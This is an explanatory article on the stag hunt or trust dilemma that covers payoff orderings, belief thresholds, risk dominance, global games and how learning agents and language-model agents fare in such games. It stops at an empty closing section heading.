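# Trust dilemma games as a test of cooperation between artificial agents

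## What is a trust dilemma?

A trust dilemma is a situation in which two or more parties all do best if they take a risk together, but a party that takes the risk alone does worst. Economists, biologists and philosophers study it as a simple mathematical game, and researchers in artificial intelligence use the same game to test whether software agents can cooperate.

The usual story for illustrating a trust dilemma comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in the second part of the *Discourse on Inequality*. Rousseau imagined early humans hunting a deer. Each of them saw that the hunt would succeed only if he stayed at his post, but when a hare came within reach he went after it, and cared very little that his companions lost their prey. Rousseau's explanation was that these people hardly thought of the next day. In the game theorists' version, two hunters do think ahead, but they may still chase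 the hare because neither knows what the other will do.

Suppose two hunters must each choose to hunt a stag or a hare without seeing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the outcome's value to the hunter whose choice labels the row, and the second is its value to the partner.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
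|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The hunters are the *players*, stag and hare are their *actions*, and the numbers are *payoffs*. A player's *best response* is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the partner hunts stag, the best response is stag, which yields 4 rather than 3. If the partner hunts hare, the best response is hare, which yields 2 rather than 0. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which every player is playing a best response, so nobody gains by changing alone. The table has two *pure* equilibria, meaning ones that involve no randomising. In one, both players hunt stag, and in the other, both hunt hare. The other two cells are not equilibria, because the lone stag hunter would gain 2 by switching to hare, and the hare hunter would gain 1 by switching to stag.

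Both players prefer the equilibrium in which they hunt stag together, which pays 4 each rather than 2, and once they are in it neither has any reason to leave. A player might still hunt hare because it pays at least 2 whatever the partner does, while stag can pay nothing. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) pointed out that a pessimist will hunt hare, and so will a cautious player who thinks the partner equally likely to do either. With the payoffs above, the cautious player averages 2 from stag and 2.5 from hare, which makes hare the *risk-dominant* choice. Skyrms concluded that rational players need "a measure of trust" to hunt stag together.

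### Fear without greed

Other numbers would do as well, provided they come in the right order. Game theorists usually call the risky joint action *cooperation* and the safe one *defection*, and give the four payoffs letters: R is the reward for mutual cooperation, T the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone. In the hunters' table R is 4, T is 3, P is 2 and S is 0. A survey of research on learning in such games by Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, gives the ordering for the stag hunt as

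R > T ≥ P > S.

The condition R > T makes joint stag hunting an equilibrium, since a player who abandons a willing partner ends up with less. The condition P > S makes joint hare hunting an equilibrium too, since a player who tries for the stag alone also ends up with less. The condition T ≥ P means that a hare hunter does at least as well when the other player hunts stag as when both hunt hare. In Skyrms's own example, T = P, with a hare worth 3 in either case. In the hunters' table, T is a little above P, as if two people chasing hares get in each other's way. Skyrms counted this variant as a stag hunt as well, because he saw the same tension in it between risk and mutual benefit.

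The word "defection" comes from a more famous game, the prisoner's dilemma, and it can mislead. In a prisoner's dilemma T > R > P > S, so each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. A third game, chicken, has the ordering T > R > S > P. Its standard story has two drivers racing towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, separated the three games by the motive for defecting. A player may defect out of *greed*, because exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with one (T > R), or out of *fear*, because cooperating with a defector pays less than defecting too (P > S). *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) turns the two motives into quantities, T − R for greed and P − S for fear.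 Here they are for the hunters' table and for the example payoffs that Fatima and colleagues give for the other two games:

| Game | R | T | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | One defects, the other cooperates |
| Trust dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 | Both cooperate, or both defect |

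A player who is certain that its partner will cooperate has a reason to defect in the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken. In the trust dilemma, that certainty removes the only reason to defect, which is the risk that the partner will defect.

The games are more closely related than the table suggests, however. Following an argument from Hobbes and Hume, Skyrms showed that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, which he noted changes the problem of cooperation without solving it. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma above is repeated, with a 60% chance of another round after each one, which makes 2.5 rounds on average. Suppose also that players have just two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the partner defects and then defect for good (a "trigger" strategy). Two trigger players earn 3 a round, or 7.5 in all. Two constant defectors earn 2 a round, or 5. When the two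 types meet, the defector earns 4 in the first round and the trigger player earns 1. Both then earn 2 in each later round, for average totals of 7 and 4. So R is 7.5, T is 7, P is 5 and S is 4, which is the ordering of a trust dilemma. Repetition removes the greed, but the fear remains because a trigger player still earns less against a constant defector (4) than another defector would (5).

### One game with several names, and some others with similar ones

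The trust dilemma is also called the "stag hunt" or the "assurance game". *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) lists the three names as synonyms and adds a fourth, "common-interest game". "Assurance" goes back to the economist Amartya Sen, whose *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967) opens by discussing an "assurance problem" alongside an "isolation paradox". Skyrms mentions "assurance game" as a name for the variant in which hare hunters compete, but Fatima and colleagues use it for the stag hunt in general.

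The *trust game*, also called the investment game, is a separate game in which two players move in turn. *Aging and wisdom*, a paper on how economic decisions change with age, describes a version in which an investor and a trustee each start with $10. The investor may send any part of this to the trustee, the experimenter triples whatever is sent, and the trustee then decides how much to give back. If the investor sends all $10 and the trustee returns $15, both gain, finishing with $15 and $25. But the trustee could keep everything and finish with $40. Anticipating this, a purely self-interested investor sends nothing, though real people often do send money. The investor has to trust the trustee to pass up a gain, whereas a stag hunter's partner has nothing to gain by deserting if they expect the hunter to cooperate. Surveys of trust are poor predictors of what people do in the investment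 game, but Bosworth proposes in *Social capital and equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* that they may still capture the kind of trust that matters in a stag hunt.

Despite its name, Coopetition-Gym's *TrustDilemma-v0*, an environment for training learning agents, uses a different game, which its developers describe as a continuous, repeated prisoner's dilemma. At each of 100 steps, two agents choose how much to invest in a joint venture, from 0 to 100. A trust score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.50, scales the payoffs up or down. The score rises when agents invest more than a baseline amount and falls three times as fast when they invest less. According to the developers, agents that consider only the current step settle on investing about 35 each, though both would do best if both invested 100.

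The name TrustDilemma-v0 has some basis. The developers expect long runs to end up at either high or low trust depending on how they begin, which resembles the effect of repetition that Skyrms described. But agents in this environment can invest little out of greed, while greed cannot be the reason for hunting hare in a stag hunt. The developers call trust hidden in one place but list it among the quantities that both agents can observe, so it is closer to a published credit rating than to a belief about the partner. A good score is evidence that an agent can resist a short-term temptation, but it is little evidence of whether the agent would take a risk on an uncertain partner.

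### More than two hunters

Real hunts often need more than two people, and so did Rousseau's. Skyrms also found this many-player problem in David Hume, who thought that two neighbours could easily agree to drain a meadow they share, but that a thousand people could not. With two, each can see that the project fails if he does not do his part. If everyone has to take part, each additional person makes success less certain. A hunter who needs one partner, and believes that partner will turn up with probability 0.9, expects the hunt to succeed 90% of the time. If he needs nine such partners, each deciding independently, he should expect success only about 39% of the time (0.9⁹).

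Most many-player versions are less strict and require only a minimum number of stag hunters. *Generalized Social Dilemmas*, a paper on the evolution of cooperation in groups of varying size, sets out a formula from Pacheco and colleagues. In it, k members of a group of N hunt stag, the hunt needs at least L of them to succeed, and each stag hunter loses c units of payoff whether or not it does. If k is at least L, every member of the group, including those who did not hunt stag, receives kV/N, where V sets the value of the catch. If k is less than L, nobody receives anything.

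The choice of L affects why players might defect. Take five players, V = 3 and c = 1. If all five must hunt stag, a full turnout pays each of them 2, a lone defector gets 0, and anyone who hunts stag without full support gets −1. This is the two-player trust dilemma on a larger scale. If only three are needed, three stag hunters earn 0.8 each, while the two who stay at home get 1.8 each because they avoid the cost. If one of those two joined the hunt, that player's payoff would drop to 1.4. A player may therefore stay at home either out of fear that too few others will hunt or out of greed, because it trusts enough others to hunt. In a game of this kind, defection alone does not reveal which motive was at work.

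### Artificial agents as hunters

Two kinds of artificial agent play these games in the research literature. A *reinforcement learner* is a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. It learns a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action for everything the agent might observe. In the hunters' table, played once, a policy is just one number, the probability of hunting stag. In grid-world versions, where agents move around a map, a hunt takes many steps, so Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation as a property of whole policies. A *language-model agent* has no training on the particular game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an agent that works from a description of the game in words and either picks actions directly or writes a program that plays.

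Researchers can test either kind of agent in *self-play*, with the partners it trained with, or in *cross-play*, with partners that trained separately. For a language model that picks its own actions, self-play means playing with another copy of the same model. Hu and colleagues (2020) reported both scores in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, because agents that do well with their training partners may have learned habits that other agents do not share.

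The trust dilemma is useful for this research because cooperation can fail in it without any conflict of interest. According to *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, biologists often assumed that behaviour that benefits everyone involved evolves easily, but much of it is worthless until several individuals do it at once. Hayler and colleagues found that artificial agents can fail to cooperate even in games where both players receive the same reward. In one of these, the first player sees a cat or a dog and can either reveal the animal, which guarantees the pair 5 points, or signal with a light, which yields 10 if the partner guesses right and −10 if not. The rules don't specify whether "light on" means cat or dog. Gemini 3 Pro used it for cat, GPT-5.2 read it as dog, and pairs of different models scored well below the guaranteed 5 points.

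Newer systems do much better. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that were asked to write, test and revise programs for a cooperative cooking game. On one kitchen layout, where partners must work out a convention as they play, conventional self-play learners averaged 145 points with the partners they had trained with and −81 with partners from other training runs. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 161 and 155, respectively.

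This does not show that such systems will hunt stag. In the cooking game and the cat-and-dog game, the partners share every gain and loss, and much of the difficulty lies in finding a common convention. In the stag hunt, both players can see which cell of the table is best, but either can give up the stag and take 3 alone, leaving a partner who waits for it with nothing. The models that failed with the light were also too bold, signalling when they should have given up some payoff for certainty, whereas the usual worry in a trust dilemma is that agents will be too cautious. Researchers therefore test language models on the stag hunt itself, as *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) does alongside the prisoner's dilemma and chicken.

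## How sure of its partner must an agent be to take the risk?

A hunter who cares only about the average payoff should go for the stag if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Let p be the probability that the partner hunts stag. In the hunters' table, stag yields 4 with probability p and nothing otherwise, an average of 4p. Hare yields an average of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The averages are equal when 4p = 2 + p, which gives p = 2/3. A hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to chase either animal therefore does better with the hare.

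This break-even probability is the *belief threshold*, p*. With letters in place of the numbers, stag pays pR + (1 − p)S and hare pays pT + (1 − p)P. Setting them equal gives

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

P − S measures fear and is 2 in the hunters' table. R − T is greed with its sign reversed. It measures what an agent loses by deserting a partner who hunts stag, which is 1 here. The threshold is P − S divided by the sum of P − S and R − T. A bigger stag therefore doesn't encourage cooperation if the hare that a deserter catches grows by the same amount, because R − T doesn't change.

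The two losses can be very unequal. In a game from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), two agents each choose to "query" or to work "locally", and they get a team bonus only if both query. Each earns 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if both work locally. If only one queries, it gets −0.10 and its partner gets 0.50. An agent therefore loses 0.05 by working locally when its partner queries, and 0.45 by querying when its partner works locally. This puts the threshold at 0.90, meaning that an agent should query only if it is at least 90% sure its partner will too. The threshold is this high even though each agent earns over 50% more when both query than when both work locally.

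### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named two ways in which one equilibrium can be better than another. An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if it gives every player a higher payoff than the other equilibrium does. In a two-player game, each player would lose something by switching while the other player stays, and the *risk-dominant* equilibrium is the one where the product of these two losses is larger. For the hunters, the product is 1 × 1 = 1 at the stag equilibrium and 2 × 2 = 4 at the hare equilibrium, so hare is risk-dominant. When both players face the same payoffs, hare is risk-dominant exactly when P − S is larger than R − T, or equivalently when p* is above 1/2.

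Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance first, although Harsanyi reversed the order in 1995. The usual argument for their original ranking is that the players know they would agree to hunt the stag if they could talk, so they should not need to talk. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, replied that this comes close to assuming that the group reasons as one, when the problem is what an individual should do. They proposed a bet in which you win $10,000 if another person, whom you cannot contact, accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if that person declines. You both gain if you both accept, but they expected many people to hesitate, even if the two could talk first. If declining pays nothing, the threshold for accepting is a 0.90 probability that the other person accepts, as in the work game.

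### Variance and attitudes to risk

So far the hunter has looked only at averages. When the partner is exactly 2/3 likely to hunt stag, both actions pay 2.67 on average, but stag pays either 4 or 0 and hare pays either 3 or 2. The usual measure of this spread is the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. For an action with two possible payoffs it equals the squared gap between them times p(1 − p):

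- Stag: 4² × 2/3 × 1/3 = 3.56
- Hare: 1² × 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.22

Stag's variance is 16 times hare's, and the ratio is the same for any p between 0 and 1.

The game itself has no randomness, so all the variance in stag's payoff comes from doubt about the partner and shrinks as that doubt does. The variance is 1.44 when the partner is 90% reliable, 0.16 at 99%, and zero at 100%. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, distinguish this kind of risk, which comes from other agents' actions, from risk in the environment. They argue that an agent should treat the two differently because other agents' strategies change over time, while the randomness of the environment stays the same.

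A *risk-neutral* agent ignores variance and uses the threshold of 2/3. A *risk-averse* agent values a variable payoff below its average, and a *risk-seeking* agent values it above. One simple way to model risk aversion is to subtract some multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of 0.1, and a partner who is 2/3 likely to hunt stag, stag is worth 2.31 and hare 2.64, so the hunter is no longer indifferent. The new threshold solves

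4p − 1.6p(1 − p) = 2 + p − 0.1p(1 − p),

which gives about 0.76.

Subtracting variance has an awkward side effect. If the multiple is 3 and the partner is equally likely to do either, hare comes out at 1.75, although it never pays less than 2. Gonzales and colleagues use a class of risk measures that rules this out by definition, because a payoff that is at least as good in every case can never get a worse score. Their standard example is the *entropic risk measure*. In the sign convention of Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, it values an uncertain payoff X at

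(1/β) · log E[exp(βX)],

where E stands for the average. A negative β gives the bad outcomes extra weight, a positive β gives the good ones extra weight, and as β approaches zero the value approaches the plain average. For small β the measure is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance, so β = −0.2 corresponds to the penalty of 0.1 above. It puts the threshold at 0.77, almost the same as before.

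The entropic threshold has the same form as the risk-neutral one, with each payoff replaced by its exponential:

p*(β) = (exp(βP) − exp(βS)) / ((exp(βR) − exp(βT)) + (exp(βP) − exp(βS))).

Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, applied it to the same payoffs as those in the hunters' table. At β = −0.5 the threshold is about 0.88. At β = 2 it is about 0.02, so a hunter this fond of risk would wait for the stag even with a partner who deserts 97 times in 100. A mild taste for risk, β ≈ 0.28, is enough to lower the threshold to 1/2.

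β and the variance penalty are hard to compare across games because they depend on the units of payoff. Multiplying every payoff in the hunters' table by ten leaves the risk-neutral threshold at 2/3. But for the agent that subtracts 0.1 times the variance, the threshold rises from 0.76 to 0.94, because variance grows with the square of the payoffs. An experimenter who awards hundreds of points rather than single points may therefore be giving a risk-averse agent a much harder test.

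Hunting stag together remains an equilibrium however risk-averse the hunters are. If a hunter is certain that its partner will hunt stag, it chooses between a sure 4 for stag and a sure 3 for hare, so risk aversion doesn't affect the choice. As β becomes more negative, the entropic threshold approaches 1 but never reaches it. Risk aversion does make the equilibrium more fragile. If the partner fails to turn up one time in twenty, a hunter with β below about −0.86 will prefer the hare.

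Agents can also end up with a poor outcome when their values of β differ. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang describe a population in which 30% have β = 2 and 70% have β = −0.5, and each agent meets partners at random. If the first group hunts stag and the second hunts hare, a partner hunts stag with probability 0.3. This is above the first group's threshold of 0.02 and below the second group's 0.88, so no agent has a reason to switch. The stag hunters average 1.2 and the hare hunters 2.3. The overall average is 1.97, slightly less than if everyone hunted hare and less than half of what everyone would get by hunting stag.

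### Thresholds in published tests

The threshold of confidence an agent needs to hunt stag varies widely across published tests of artificial agents. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses the hunters' table as its standard stag hunt, along with a "risky" version that adds 1 to every payoff except the lone stag hunter's. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) gave the lone stag hunter a payoff of −10. They also tested values from −5 to −100, which correspond to thresholds from 0.86 to 0.99. Gonzales and colleagues use a hare worth 2 whatever the partner does, and *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) gives the lone stag hunter 1 instead of 0. Each change lowers the threshold to exactly 1/2, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.

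With more than two players, an agent must first work out the chance that enough others will hunt stag. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) gives the calculation for a group of N in which at least M must hunt stag. If each of the other N − 1 players hunts stag independently with probability q, the agent calculates the chance that at least M − 1 of them do. Stag is worth choosing if its average payoff, given that chance of success, is at least as high as the sure payoff from hare.

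*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) uses a four-player game that appeared earlier in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025). Stag pays 10 if all four players choose it and 0 otherwise, while hare always pays 3. Choosing stag is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that all three partners choose it is at least 30%. If each partner independently chooses stag with probability q, that chance is q³, so q must be at least 67%. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) has a ten-player version that pays 20 for a unanimous stag hunt and 12 for hare.

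| Game | Payoffs | Chance of success needed | Confidence needed in each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunters' table | R 4, S 0, T 3, P 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "Risky" stag hunt, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality* | R 5, S 0, T 4, P 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gonzales and colleagues | R 4, S 0, T 2, P 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* | R 4, S 1, T 3, P 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
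| Tang and colleagues | R 4, S −10, T 3, P 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| All four needed, *Byzantine Cheap Talk* | stag 10 or 0, hare 3 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| All ten needed, *Steering Emergent Behavior* | stag 20 or 0, hare 12 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Three of five needed, Liu and colleagues | stag 4 or 0, hare 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The number of hunters is a poor predictor of how confident an agent must be in its partners. An agent needs no more confidence in each partner in the four-player game than in the two-player hunters' table, because the four-player game's stag is worth more than three hares. In Liu and colleagues' five-player game, the required confidence is 0.16 when the hunt needs two stag hunters, 0.39 when it needs three, 0.61 when it needs four and 0.84 when it needs all five. If one is enough, there is no dilemma, since a lone hunter always succeeds.

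The last column depends heavily on the assumption that partners decide independently. Liu and colleagues call this an approximation, and it cannot be exactly right in their experiments, because the agents move in turn and see what earlier ones report. If the other players were certain to act as a block, all hunting stag or all hunting hare, the ten-player threshold would fall from 0.94 to 0.60 and the four-player threshold from 0.67 to 0.30, but the three-of-five threshold would rise from 0.39 to 0.50. Copies of one language model may well behave somewhat like a block. If so, they would need less confidence in each partner than the table lists for hunts that need everyone, and their success in those hunts would be weaker evidence that the model would take the same risk among strangers.

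### How slight doubts about payoffs can rule out the stag

An agent can use the threshold to decide what to do once it has a belief about its partner, but not to form that belief. The theory of *global games* offers an answer. In a global game, chance determines the payoffs and each player sees them with some error. Van Damme and Carlsson proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) that rational players in two-player, two-action games must choose the risk-dominant action as these errors approach zero.

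Suppose two hunters each get 4 if they catch a stag together, a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, and a hunter who goes after a hare gets x whatever the partner does. Suppose also that both hunters know x. If x is above 4, hunting hare is always better. If x is below 0, meaning that catching a hare takes more effort than the hare is worth, hunting stag is always better. If x is between 0 and 4, both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria.

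Now let each hunter look around the forest and form a private estimate of x, with a small error. Assume also that neither had any idea of x beforehand, so a hunter's own estimate gives no clue as to whether the partner's is higher or lower. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A hunter with an estimate above 4 hunts hare, whatever the partner might do.
2. A hunter whose estimate is exactly 4 knows that the partner's is equally likely to be higher or lower. If it is higher, the partner hunts hare. The partner therefore hunts stag with probability 1/2 at most, which makes stag worth no more than 2, against 4 for the hare.
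3. With so large a gap, hare must still be better at estimates a little below 4. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the method that Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, use for a similar investment game shows that hare is better down to 3.78.
4. Each hunter can work this out about the other, so 3.78 takes the place of 4 and the argument starts again. The next rounds rule out stag down to 3.60 and then 3.44.
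5. The process continues until the cutoff reaches 2, where an even chance of company makes stag worth exactly as much as hare.

The same reasoning also works upwards to 2, starting from estimates below 0, where hunters always choose stag. So each hunter chooses stag if their estimate is below 2 and hare if it is above. This is the rule of risk dominance, because p* is exactly 1/2 when x is 2. Smaller errors only add more rounds to the argument. In the hunters' table p* is 2/3, so rational hunters with slight private errors of this kind would choose hare, even if both were nearly certain of the payoffs and could see that stag was better for both.

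Few real agents would carry out such a long chain of reasoning, but Morris and Shin point out that a simple rule of thumb gives the same result. In a large group, each player acts as if every possible proportion of stag hunters were equally likely. Van Damme and Carlsson found a similar rule for their many-player stag hunt, in which each player treats every possible number of other stag hunters, from none to all, as equally likely. In the four-player game from *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, this rule gives the hunt a one-in-four chance of succeeding, so stag is worth 2.5 and the player should take the sure 3. When three of five players are needed, the chance is three in five, so stag is worth 2.4, which is better than the sure 2.

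For more than two players, however, theories of equilibrium selection no longer agree. Harsanyi and Selten define risk dominance in larger groups using an imagined observer, who supposes that each hunter expects the others to act as a block and that every probability a hunter might give to the block choosing stag is equally likely. In the four-player game, a hunter chooses stag if that probability is above 0.3, so the observer puts the chance of each hunter doing so at 70%. Against three such partners, stag is worth 10 × 0.7³ = 3.43 on average, which is more than the 3 from hare, so stag is risk-dominant by this definition. Liu and colleagues call universal hare the risk-dominant equilibrium whenever the hunt needs at least two people, but Harsanyi and Selten's procedure selects stag when three of five hunters are enough. The belief thresholds in the table avoid this dispute because they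 show only how much confidence an agent needs, not how much it ought to have.

The global-games argument also depends on the kind of doubt. Yildiz shows in his lecture slides on *Global Games* that private errors must be small compared with the uncertainty that the players share beforehand. If both shrink together in certain proportions, the cutoff can end up anywhere between the two extremes, depending on what everyone expected x to be. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, extends the result to any number of players and actions, but shows that the outcome may then depend on the fine details of the errors.

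Van Damme and Carlsson gave an example in which the conclusion fails. Everyone knows what an ordinary hare is worth, but each hunter has a small, independent chance of meeting one so fat that he will leave the hunt for it. A hunter who sees only an ordinary hare learns nothing about what the others have seen, so the chain of reasoning never starts. Hunting stag remains an equilibrium as long as such temptations are rare enough. With the payoffs of the ten-player game, a 5% chance for each hunter is rare enough, but 6% is not.

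In many tests of language models, the agents have no private errors about the payoffs. Liu and colleagues, for example, put the full payoffs in every agent's instructions. The theory of global games therefore does not predict that these agents will choose hare, though an agent unsure whether its partner has read the rules the same way is in a somewhat similar position to one with private errors. Reinforcement learners usually have to estimate the payoffs from experience, but they choose by trial and error rather than by reasoning about what a partner might believe.

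## Which outcome does learning settle on?

When the belief threshold is above 1/2, learning agents usually end up hunting hare unless they start out strongly inclined to hunt stag. In a trust dilemma, a learner can reach either equilibrium without reasoning about its partner, just by repeatedly shifting towards whichever action gives the higher payoff. The starting points that lead to stag make up the stag equilibrium's *basin of attraction*.

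### Two learners adjusting to each other

Let a be the first hunter's probability of choosing stag and b the second's. As a increases, the first hunter's average payoff changes at the rate

((R − T) + (P − S)) × (b − p*),

which is 3b − 2 in the hunters' table. The rate is positive only if b is above p*. Each hunter therefore moves towards stag only while the other's probability of hunting stag is above the threshold. Its own probability makes no difference to the direction.

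This way of learning is called *gradient ascent*. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013) analysed it for all games with two players and two actions in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, first presented in 2000. They assumed that both players know the payoffs, see each other's current probabilities and adjust in tiny steps. The players' average payoffs then always approach those of some Nash equilibrium. In some games the probabilities cycle forever, but in a trust dilemma they settle, almost always with both hunters certain to choose the same animal.

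If both hunters start with a probability of hunting stag above the threshold of 2/3, both learn to hunt stag, and if both start below it, both learn to hunt hare. When one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on which crosses the threshold first. Suppose the first hunter starts at 0.9 and the second at 0.5. The first hunter's probability falls at a rate of 0.5 because its partner is below the threshold, while the second's rises at a rate of 0.7 because its partner is above it. The second gets above 2/3 before the first drops below it, so both end up hunting stag. If the first hunter had started at 0.8, the second's probability would have risen at a rate of only 0.4. The first would have dropped below 2/3 before the second got above it, and both would have ended up hunting hare.

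The average of the two probabilities decides the race. It moves away from p* in whichever direction it starts, so the pair reaches stag if the average starts above p* and hare if it starts below. If each hunter's starting probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance of reaching stag when p* is at least 1/2 is

2(1 − p*)².

This is 50% when p* is 1/2, 22% in the hunters' table, and 1.4% when p* is 11/12, as in the game where a lone stag hunter gets −10.

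### A looser bound, and some early experiments

Tang and colleagues proved a limit on the same chance in 2021. They wrote ε for the ratio of R − T to P − S, which is 1/2 in the hunters' table. For ε below 1, their Theorem 1 puts the chance of reaching stag from a random start at no more than

(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²).

Since p* equals 1/(1 + ε), this equals 1 − p*², the chance that at least one hunter starts above the threshold. The pair can reach stag only if at least one hunter does, but one is not always enough, as the pair that started at 0.8 and 0.5 shows. The limit is therefore well above the actual chance. The table below compares the limit with the actual chance for the hunters' payoffs and for Tang and colleagues' payoffs (R = 4, T = 3, P = 1), with various penalties for hunting stag alone.

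| Lone stag hunter's payoff | Threshold p* | Upper limit from Theorem 1 | Chance with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hunters' table) | 0.667 | 56% | 22% |
| −5 | 0.857 | 27% | 4.1% |
| −10 | 0.917 | 16% | 1.4% |
| −20 | 0.955 | 8.9% | 0.41% |
| −50 | 0.981 | 3.8% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 0.990 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

The gap affects how many times training must be restarted before a pair learns to hunt stag. Tang and colleagues inferred from their theorem that this takes at least on the order of 1/ε attempts. With exact gradients it takes on the order of 1/ε², because the chance of success shrinks with the square of ε. At a penalty of −10, about one random start in 72 succeeds, while the theorem's upper bound is one in six.

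Tang and colleagues also tried the game with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which they described as state of the art. They ran it ten times at each of four penalties (−5, −20, −50 and −100). The agents rarely reached stag, and did so less often as the penalty grew. This fits the theory, but ten runs are too few to check the percentages, since even at −5 the formula predicts fewer than one success in ten runs.

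Unlike the idealised learners, PPO estimates its gradients from samples of play, and its neural network often starts close to even odds between the actions rather than at a random probability between 0 and 1. From exactly even odds, exact gradients lead to hare whenever p* is above 1/2, so a success from there depends on luck in the sampling. These results cover one algorithm in 2021 and don't show what later agents would do.

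### The learning rule matters too

Two pairs of learners with the same payoffs and starting point can reach different equilibria if they adjust their strategies differently. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) mapped a stag hunt's basins of attraction by starting ordinary policy-gradient learners from 441 evenly spaced points. The learners settled on stag from 27% of those points.

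Their learners adjusted a number that an S-shaped curve converts into the probability of hunting stag, as is common in neural networks, rather than adjusting the probability directly. The probability therefore changes slowly when it is close to 0 or 1. With the payoffs in the hunters' table, this difference alone would enlarge the stag basin from 22% of starting points to about 30%. For example, a pair starting at 0.9 and 0.4 goes to hare under the simpler rule but to stag under this one, because the first hunter's probability falls slowly while the second's rises at almost full speed.

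The outcome also depends on the size of the learning steps. With tiny steps, the hunters who started at 0.9 and 0.5 always reach stag. If they jump straight to their best responses, the result depends on who moves first. If the eager hunter moves first, it switches to hare and its partner follows, but if the doubtful hunter moves first, it switches to stag and the eager one keeps hunting stag.

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which Skyrms showed can have the structure of a trust dilemma. The agents estimate the long-run value of each action over a batch of rounds, then move the values they act on part of the way towards the new estimates. The size of this step does not change which outcomes are equilibria, but it does change which starting points lead to each one. Smaller steps made cooperation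 more likely with some settings and universal defection more likely with others, so slower learning does not reliably increase cooperation.

### Populations that make mistakes

In other models, a large population learns instead of a pair. Agents meet partners at random, and from time to time one of them reconsiders its action. It observes the share of the population hunting stag and usually picks the action that does best against that share, but occasionally it picks the other one, by mistake or as an experiment.

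Without mistakes, a population with the hunters' payoffs ends up hunting stag if more than two-thirds of it hunts stag at the start, and hare if less than two-thirds does. With mistakes, neither outcome lasts forever, because enough mistakes close together will push the population across that threshold. How long each outcome tends to last depends on how many mistakes it takes to leave it.

Take 100 risk-neutral hunters. If they all hunt hare, stag becomes the better choice only once 67 of them are hunting it, so leaving hare takes 67 mistakes. If they all hunt stag, hare becomes the better choice once the number of stag hunters drops to 66, so leaving stag takes only 34. Let ε now stand for the probability of a mistake. Over a long enough period, the time with everyone hunting stag, divided by the time with everyone hunting hare, is

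(ε / (1 − ε))³³.

Even at a 10% error rate, this is about 3 × 10⁻³².

An outcome is *stochastically stable* if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as the error rate approaches zero. For these hunters, the only such outcome is everyone hunting hare. In any large risk-neutral population of this kind, hare is the stable outcome when p* is above 1/2 and stag when it is below, so learning settles on the risk-dominant equilibrium. The standard references for this result are *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* by Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* by Young (1993). The theory of global games led to the same equilibrium through a long chain of reasoning, whereas agents here reach it by reacting to the current mix of stag and hare hunters and sometimes making errors.

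### Attitudes to risk in the long run

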